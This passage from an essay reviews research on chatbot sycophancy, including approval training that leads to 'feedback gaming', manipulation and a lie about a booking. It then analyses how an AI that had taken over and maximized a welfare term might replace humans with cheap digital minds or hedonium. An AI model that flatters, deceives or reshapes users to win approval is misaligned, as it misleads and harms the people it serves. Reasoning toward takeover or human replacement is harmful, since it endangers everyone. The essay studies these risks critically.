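More recent models still often agree with users. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini with and without instructions to put accuracy first. On one test, the model agreed with users' stated views 71.7 per cent of the time without the instructions and 54.8 per cent with them. On another, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers. Its accuracy was 59.6 per cent without the instructions and 81.9 per cent with them, so it could resist pressure much better than it normally did.

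Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of four versions of the chatbot, and another 198 get its feedback on emails they had written. People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But two versions instructed to flatter people got no better ratings than the default.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, also found a limit to how much flattery people want. Participants in their experiment considered an especially sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one. The researchers then sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no sign that newer models were more sycophantic.

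These results make it less likely that competition for users will push companies towards ever more flattery. They are less informative about what a stronger optimizer would do. The researchers made their chatbots more sycophantic by changing the instructions, which is a clumsy way to please people. A system that searched for whatever people liked most might find something subtler.

### What flattering chatbots do to people

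*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known experiments. The researchers first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every poster was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time on average.

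In two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict of this kind and read a reply that either supported them or said they were wrong. In a third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The support made people surer that they were right and less willing to apologize or make amends:

| Effect of a supportive reply | Imagined conflicts | Real conflicts |
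|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | Up 43% and 62% | Up 25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | Down 21% and 28% | Down 10% |

When participants wrote to the other person, half of those who had received support apologized or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the rest. People who had discussed a real conflict with the supportive chatbot also rated themselves 13 per cent more likely to use it again. This is the main evidence for the "dependence" in the study's title, and it is fairly weak, because people can want to use a chatbot again after one conversation without depending on it.

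The other chatbot was also far from neutral. Its instructions were to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to an earlier version of the study (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Some of the difference may therefore come from that chatbot's criticism, and the experiments can't show how much.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants in all. In one, 592 people discussed a personal problem with a flattering or a neutral chatbot, then imagined discussing it with someone close to them. Those who had used the flattering chatbot expected to need more effort to make that person understand. The difference was small, at 0.18 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person from the flattered group would expect more effort than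 a randomly chosen person from the neutral group about 55 per cent of the time.

In the longest study, which lasted three weeks, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters. By the end, people with the flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group. The two groups did not differ in time spent with other people or in general mood.

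Ibrahim and colleagues listed social satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so this result especially needs replicating. In their separate experiment on conflicts, which had 1,099 participants, a flattering chatbot didn't make people blame the other person more or consider their perspective less than a neutral one did. Cheng asked different questions, so the results are compatible, but Ibrahim's finding is another reason to suspect that the critical chatbot accounts for part of Cheng's effect.

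In a more encouraging study, Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before they decided. The chatbot gave 63 per cent more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it, yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no chatbot. Even an especially sycophantic version did not push them further apart than having no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82 per cent expected the chatbot to drive people apart.

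The likely explanation is that the chatbot also gave people useful information and they made some allowance for its flattery. Information probably helps more with an investment than with a family quarrel, where the chatbot gets only one person's account. The studies also make different comparisons. A flattering adviser could be better than no adviser, as Conlon and Schwardmann found, and still be worse than a frank one.

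It is unclear how much knowing about the flattery protects people from it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compared three kinds of label with no label and found that labels changed how people saw the AI but not how much it influenced them. It is also unclear whether the effects build up over time. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues in which the kind of chatbot people received made no significant difference. People who chose to use it more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but they may have used it more because they were lonely.

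### Pleasing people or changing them

There is good evidence that chatbots too often give people the answers they like. Williams and colleagues produced this behavior by training chatbots on user approval, and OpenAI released a model that behaved this way. Naveed and Fain found that people prefer a less accurate chatbot.

The claim that chatbots change people to make them like the chatbots' answers needs more support. Someone would have to show that people's standards shift in the chatbots' favour, and that training selects answers because they have this effect.

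The three-week trial offers some evidence of a shift. People felt better understood by the flattering chatbot over time, although it remembered nothing between conversations, and they became less satisfied with human company than the neutral group. What they value may have changed, or human company may have seemed worse by comparison, as someone's own cooking might after a week of good restaurants. Ibrahim and colleagues had instructed the chatbot to be agreeable, so the trial doesn't show that training would lead a chatbot to have this effect.

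No study here shows that a chatbot trained on user approval would change people's values or tastes. Williams and colleagues call what they found "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper, more lasting changes to people, such as changes in their values. Their closest case to tampering is the chatbot that got users to try smoking and received better ratings afterwards. But the researchers had decided in advance that those users would enjoy smoking, so the chatbot changed the users' behavior but not their tastes.

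The researchers also tried rewarding the chatbot over conversations of up to ten steps, which should have given it more reason to influence people early in a conversation and benefit later. The training was too unstable for harmful behavior to increase much. That could change as training methods improve. It is reasonable to predict that approval training will produce chatbots that reshape people's preferences, but nobody has observed this yet.

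### Training for long-term wellbeing

OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the withdrawn update, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Several researchers have proposed going further.

*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies offer at least one optional mode trained for users' long-term wellbeing. Users could choose a chatbot that carries out requests, one that thinks a problem through with them, or a coach that challenges them, and they could always overrule the chatbot. Developers would judge it by results such as whether people regretted its advice or made progress towards their goals.

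These results take weeks to appear and have many other causes, so it is hard to tell which answer contributed to them. As Anderson and colleagues point out, developers therefore tend to train on something quicker to measure, such as how helpful an answer seems. *RLHS* (2025) tries to avoid the wait by simulating what happens after a conversation and asking for a rating that takes it into account. This should work well against the lie about the booking, because a user who learns there is no ticket will withdraw their approval.

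Ratings given in hindsight reflect only the harm that people have come to recognize. If a chatbot encouraged someone to stop speaking to their sister, they might still be glad of it a year later, whether or not it was good for them. Measuring approval over a longer period could reduce flattery, but it could also give the system a stronger reason to change its users, as in Carroll's example of Bob and the conspiracy theories. A chatbot that taught someone to prefer its company to other people's might lose approval in the first week and more than make up for it over a year.

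Another approach is to measure more than approval. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, propose tracking people's physical, emotional, financial, relational and spiritual wellbeing, along with the state of the planet. They would combine what people report with records and observed behavior, and would not let a gain in one area hide a serious loss in another. A chatbot would find this much harder to exploit than approval ratings, since it can't improve someone's bank balance by flattering them. But Ruan and colleagues don't consider their framework ready to serve as an AI's reward function. Using several measures would also protect people much less if an AI could affect every measure, including bank balances.

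*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, questions whether any measure should have this role. The paper argues that AI should support human flourishing but warns against treating wellbeing as a single objective to maximize. It would let people and communities decide what a system should pursue on their behalf, and some might choose one that simply follows instructions.

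With today's chatbots, that choice protects people, because they can turn off a coach they dislike and companies can withdraw a bad update. While people keep that power, a better measure is also worth having, even if it only replaces obvious failures with rarer ones, because they can go on correcting it. After a takeover they would lose that power, and an AI whose welfare term rewarded satisfaction over a whole lifetime would have decades in which changing people's tastes could increase its reward.

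## Replacing people with cheaper happy minds

An AI that wanted more satisfaction could get it from new minds instead of existing people. If its standard adds up welfare regardless of whose it is, the AI would treat a person as one way of turning resources into welfare and compare people with every other kind of mind it could build.

Shulman and Bostrom use the term *super-beneficiary* for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. The idea develops Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which digital minds might qualify. Some concern the quality of the mind's life, such as stronger pleasures. Others concern only the resources needed to support it, since a digital mind needs no housing and doesn't fall ill or age. It might also run thousands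 of times faster than a brain, and so fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year.

One critic objects, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, that the list doesn't distinguish between a single mind that outweighs a person and a crowd of minds that outweighs people by its numbers. An AI that added up welfare would treat the two alike, but one that compared claims one at a time would side with a person against any number of minds that each had less at stake.

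### What a trillionth of the Sun could support

Going by NASA's *Basic Facts about the Sun*, a trillionth of the Sun's output is about 380 terawatts. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *How much energy does a person use in a year?* puts American energy use in 2023 at 279 million British thermal units per person, including industry and transport, which averages about 9,300 watts. Rounding up to 10,000 watts each, the AI's budget of 380 terawatts would support about 38 billion people. The eight billion now alive would need about a fifth of it. This leaves out the sunlight that grows their food, but the budget would still cover everyone if each person needed four times as much.

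A human brain runs on about 20 watts. If the AI could run a happy mind on the same power, it could have about 19 trillion of them. If a much simpler mind could be happy on 0.02 watts, it could have 19 quadrillion. That last wattage is invented, and so are the welfare scores here:

| Use of the budget | Watts per mind | Number of minds | Welfare of each | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People living well | 10,000 | 38 billion | 100 | 3.8 trillion |
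| Blissful brain-sized minds | 20 | 19 trillion | 200 | 3.8 quadrillion |
| Tiny, faintly happy minds | 0.02 | 19 quadrillion | 1 | 19 quadrillion |

By the AI's standard, brain-sized minds produce 1,000 times as much welfare per unit of energy as people do, and tiny minds produce 5,000 times as much. Different welfare scores would not easily change this ranking. A tiny mind uses a 500,000th of the power a person does, so the AI would prefer tiny minds even if each had only a 400,000th of a person's welfare. It would therefore give people no energy, even though there is plenty for everyone alive.

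Capping the welfare term would not save people either. Suppose the AI wants no more total welfare than eight billion people living well would provide, which is 800 billion on this scale. Providing that much takes 80 terawatts with people but only 16 gigawatts with tiny minds, and the AI could use the power it saved for its other goals.

### Hedonium

The extreme version of this replacement produces hedonium, which the LessWrong wiki describes as a uniform substance with limited consciousness, in a constant state of supreme bliss. EA Forum's *Hedonium* traces the word to a 2012 essay by Carl Shulman.

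Bostrom explained in 2014, in a passage reprinted in *Hedonium*, how an AI whose final goal was pleasure might save resources. It would build efficient computing hardware and run euphoric digital minds on it. It would leave out anything not needed for pleasure, perhaps including memory, perception, planning and language. It might simulate the remaining parts coarsely, look up stored results instead of repeating common calculations, and have many minds share most of their machinery. The AI would accept each shortcut as long as the result still met its own definition of pleasure.

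It isn't obvious that the best mind for this purpose would be small. Suppose a mind that runs on w watts has welfare cw^p, where c and p are constants. A budget of E watts supports E/w such minds, so total welfare is

(E/w) × cw^p = cEw^(p − 1).

If a mind's welfare is proportional to its power raised to the exponent p, the best size for minds depends on p. If p is less than 1, welfare falls more slowly than power as minds shrink, so the AI should make them as small as it can. With p = 0.5, minds with a thousandth of the power give about 32 times the total welfare for the same total power. If p is more than 1, the AI should put all the power into a few giant minds.

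Human-sized minds would be the best choice only if the relationship between a mind's size and its efficiency at producing welfare changed direction near the human scale. Shulman and Bostrom think this would be a suspicious coincidence, although it could happen if the concept of welfare was itself based on human experience. An AI that learned the concept from human writing might have such a concept. Even then, human brains would probably not be the most efficient for their size. Much of the cortex processes detailed vision, and an AI could leave that part out, since blind people are no less conscious than anyone else.

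### The repugnant conclusion

Choosing the tiny minds over people living well is a version of what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* quotes his 1984 claim that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better even though its members have lives "barely worth living". In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) compares this to a heap of bottles that each hold one drop of milk. Enough of these bottles would together hold more milk than any given number of full ones.

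The conclusion is hard to avoid. If ten billion people have a welfare of 100 each, adding ten billion more at 50, without making anyone worse off, hardly seems to make the world worse. Redistributing welfare so that all twenty billion are at 80 then looks like an improvement, because it raises the average from 75 to 80 and removes the inequality. But repeating these two steps eventually produces a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. Arrhenius and Andersson (2022), in *The Repugnant Conclusion*, point out that this is a problem for every moral theory on which welfare matters at all, other things being equal, and not only for theories that rank populations by total welfare.

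Philosophers have proposed several other ways to value populations. Applied to the three uses of the budget, they give different instructions:

| View | What it counts | What the AI would do |
|---|---|---|
| Total | The sum of welfare | Build the tiny minds |
| Average | Welfare per mind | Build the happiest minds it can, however few |
| Critical level, set at 10 | Each mind's welfare minus 10 | Build the brain-sized minds |
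| Diminishing value | Good lives, but each extra one for less, up to a limit | Build the brain-sized minds |
| Lexical superiority | Enough excellent lives beat any number of much less good ones | Reject the tiny minds, then decide whether people or blissful minds have the better lives |
| Existing people only | The welfare of those now alive | Keep them, and raise their scores as far as possible |

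Most of these views avoid the repugnant conclusion but don't help the people alive today. With a critical level, each tiny mind counts as a loss of 9 points, but brain-sized minds still outscore people by more than a thousand to one. On the average view, existing people could even make the outcome worse, because anyone less happy than the new minds lowers the average.

In 2016, Parfit favored lexical superiority. He thought that no number of drab lives, with little in them but muzak and potatoes, could be better than a world of many people with very good lives. That would rule out replacing people with the tiny minds. But he found a world of beings who each lived for one ecstatic hour significantly less repugnant, since it would still contain some of the best things in life. An AI that agreed with him might therefore still replace people with ecstatic minds.

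In a 2021 joint statement, 29 philosophers and economists said that a theory does not have to avoid the repugnant conclusion to be adequate. Some of them thought the conclusion was true.

### Are people replaceable?

All of this assumes that a new mind's happiness can make up for the loss of a person. Philosophers have debated that assumption mostly when discussing eating meat. In 1896 the essayist Leslie Stephen wrote that "the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon", because without it there would be no pigs. Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, calls this the replaceability argument. It holds that killing an animal can be acceptable if another animal with an equally pleasant life takes its place.

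Singer explains that the total view treats sentient beings as if they were receptacles for something valuable, so breaking one doesn't matter as long as none of the contents spill. He warns meat eaters who rely on this argument that it justifies more than they want. If it is good to create happy life, then we should get rid of nearly all humans to make room for a larger number of small, happy animals, unless happy people are better than happy animals for some other reason. Singer meant this as an objection, but the AI would be doing very nearly the same thing.

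Singer thought people were different because they want to go on living. He compared desires to debts. Satisfying a desire you already have is good, but creating a new one and then satisfying it only cancels the debt, which is why people don't make themselves thirsty just so they can drink. An AI that accepted this would gain nothing by building minds with easily satisfied desires. But it would have a reason to stop people from having children, since even a very happy child will have some desires that nobody can satisfy. Singer saw this problem and added a kind of value that doesn't depend on desires, to explain why a world full of good lives is better than an empty one.

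McMahan (2025) argues in *Are animals* that this defence fails. If satisfying a new desire only cancelled a debt, nobody could have positive welfare from getting what they wanted, because everyone begins life with no desires. If the separate value of good lives can outweigh unsatisfied desires, as it must for having children to be permissible, then enough new good lives can also outweigh one person's desire to live.

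McMahan thinks a person's interest in continuing to live counts for much more than the benefit of creating somebody new, but he accepts that enough new people could outweigh it. With the invented scores, the power that supports one person could run 500 brain-sized minds with 1,000 times the person's welfare, so even an AI that gave existing people's interests a hundred times the usual weight would replace them.

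His solution is a moral constraint against killing people, even when killing them would produce more welfare. This is a reasonable principle for humans, but a welfare term doesn't include it. An AI that did obey it could still replace everyone within about a century by preventing births and giving each person's share of the budget to other minds when that person died.

### A term that mentions humans

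The obvious safeguard against replacing people is that an AI that cares about human welfare in particular should give no weight to happy minds running on chips.

How well this works depends on what the AI counts as human. If it goes by biology, a living human brain in a tank presumably qualifies, and a brain needs 20 watts instead of 10,000. Even allowing ten times as much to keep the brain alive, the budget would support nearly two trillion of them. If the AI goes by how a mind works, a digital copy of a person qualifies too, and the AI could then simplify the copy. A human who loses their sight, memory or speech is still human, so an AI that removed these one at a time might never reach a point where the mind stopped being human by its own concept. Or it could prefer Habryka's exaggerated human to any real one.

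In a debate about whether AIs would be kind, one writer suggested that an AI might copy everyone's mental states and fill the universe with the copies, each frozen in a moment of bliss. The writer argued, as Soares did about preserving nature, that people would often remake the things they value if they could. For example, someone who loves their country might change its culture so much that other patriots would find it abhorrent.

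As an exception, the same writer mentioned that hardly anyone would want to take their friends apart and rebuild them to suit their own taste. People care about their friends as particular people, not as examples of a type. The writer didn't expect an AI to care about humans in that way.

### A term tied to people now alive

Suppose an AI's welfare term covered only the eight billion people alive when it took over. This would fit the philosopher Jan Narveson's view that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". New minds would add nothing to the AI's score, so it would have no reason to replace anyone. It would also have a strong reason to keep everyone alive as long as possible, since each death would permanently remove someone who counted.

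The term has drawbacks for anyone not on the list. Children born later would count only to the extent that their parents' welfare depended on them. Shulman and Bostrom raise a similar objection to strict versions of Narveson's view, which imply that we have no moral reason to protect future generations from climate change.

One could extend the term to everyone who will exist whatever the AI does, which Singer calls the prior-existence view. After a takeover, this would add almost nobody. Singer points out that even a change in energy policy affects who meets whom, and therefore which children are born. An AI that controlled people's surroundings would affect nearly every conception, so almost every future child's existence would depend on what it did.

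The AI would not replace the people on the list, but it could still redesign them. The budget comes to about 48,000 watts per person, and the AI would look for the use of that power that gave each person the highest score. Shulman and Bostrom note that people who already exist could benefit from having their minds run faster. If a digital copy of a brain took 20 watts at normal speed, and power rose in proportion to speed, each person's share would give them about 2,400 years of experience every calendar year. An AI that counted experienced time would therefore have reason to digitize everyone on the list and remove whatever stopped them from enjoying that time.

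Copying is another gap. Shulman and Bostrom say it may be unclear whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or the same person running twice. If the AI counts a copy as the same person, it could fill the budget with copies of whoever on the list was easiest to make happy.

McMahan thinks that gaining and satisfying new desires makes someone's life better only if the person keeps a high degree of psychological continuity, meaning that enough of their memories, desires and character carry over. If the measure of welfare included this condition, an AI that turned a person into a contented stranger would get no credit for the stranger's welfare. That would rule out sudden redesign, but perhaps not a redesign spread over centuries, in which the person changed only slightly each year.

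### Could replacement be good?

A total utilitarian might welcome much of this. Shulman and Bostrom point out that, on many views that value new good lives, a future full of super-beneficiaries would be immensely attractive and failing to create one would be a catastrophe. If such beings already existed, a simple utilitarian would have to conclude that people should give them everything and let humanity die out once it was no longer useful. The hedonist's defence of permanent bliss for humans applies equally to digital minds.

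This is hard to dismiss as an error. Anyone who says that a digital mind matters less than a person with the same experiences needs to explain why. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people used to defend the oppression of other groups with similar claims about the special status of their own. People who are horrified by a universe of happy machines might only be favoring their own kind.

But humans are not obviously wrong to take their own side when the alternative is losing their lives and everything they care about. Shulman and Bostrom prefer a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent of resources and humanity survives and gets the rest. A total utilitarian would lose almost nothing, and ordinary people might get more than 90 per cent of what they could want, because total resources would be astronomically large.

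If the AI had only one star, that 0.01 per cent share of its welfare budget would be 38 gigawatts, or less than 5 watts for each person alive, which is too little to support them. Keeping everybody in comfort would take about a fifth of the budget, so a total utilitarian would have to give up a fifth of the possible welfare. With a hundred billion stars, the same 0.01 per cent would be more than 20,000 times the sunlight that reaches Earth. Shulman and Bostrom's reasons for compromise include moral uncertainty and the need to get along with others, but an AI that had taken over and was sure of its standard would have neither.

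### Would the minds feel anything?

Even a total utilitarian should object if the new minds feel nothing. Each of Bostrom's shortcuts saves resources by removing something that accompanies pleasure in every creature we know of. Pleasure may depend on the process a brain goes through, which the AI would skip by looking up a stored result. If a thousand minds share nearly all their machinery, there may be only one pleasure, which the AI counts a thousand times. A frozen mental state, which would need storage but no power, is more doubtful still because nothing happens in it.

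A theory of consciousness might not prevent these mistakes. Shulman and Bostrom note that many theories precise enough to apply to computers seem to imply that very simple systems are conscious. A human researcher would probably doubt a theory that implied a trivial circuit had feelings, but an AI that had adopted the theory as its standard would have found a way to produce welfare, by that standard, using very few resources.

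An AI that cared about real feelings but was unsure where they occurred would be more careful, though not necessarily in a way that helped people. With the invented scores, it would prefer the tiny minds to people if it thought there was more than a 1 in 5,000 chance that the tiny minds felt anything. If it was confident that the brain-sized minds had feelings, it would choose the tiny ones only if it put their chance of feeling above 1 in 5. Doubt would therefore tend to make it build larger minds, more like human ones. It would choose people only if it thought there was less than a 1 in 1,000 chance that even a brain-sized digital mind could feel.
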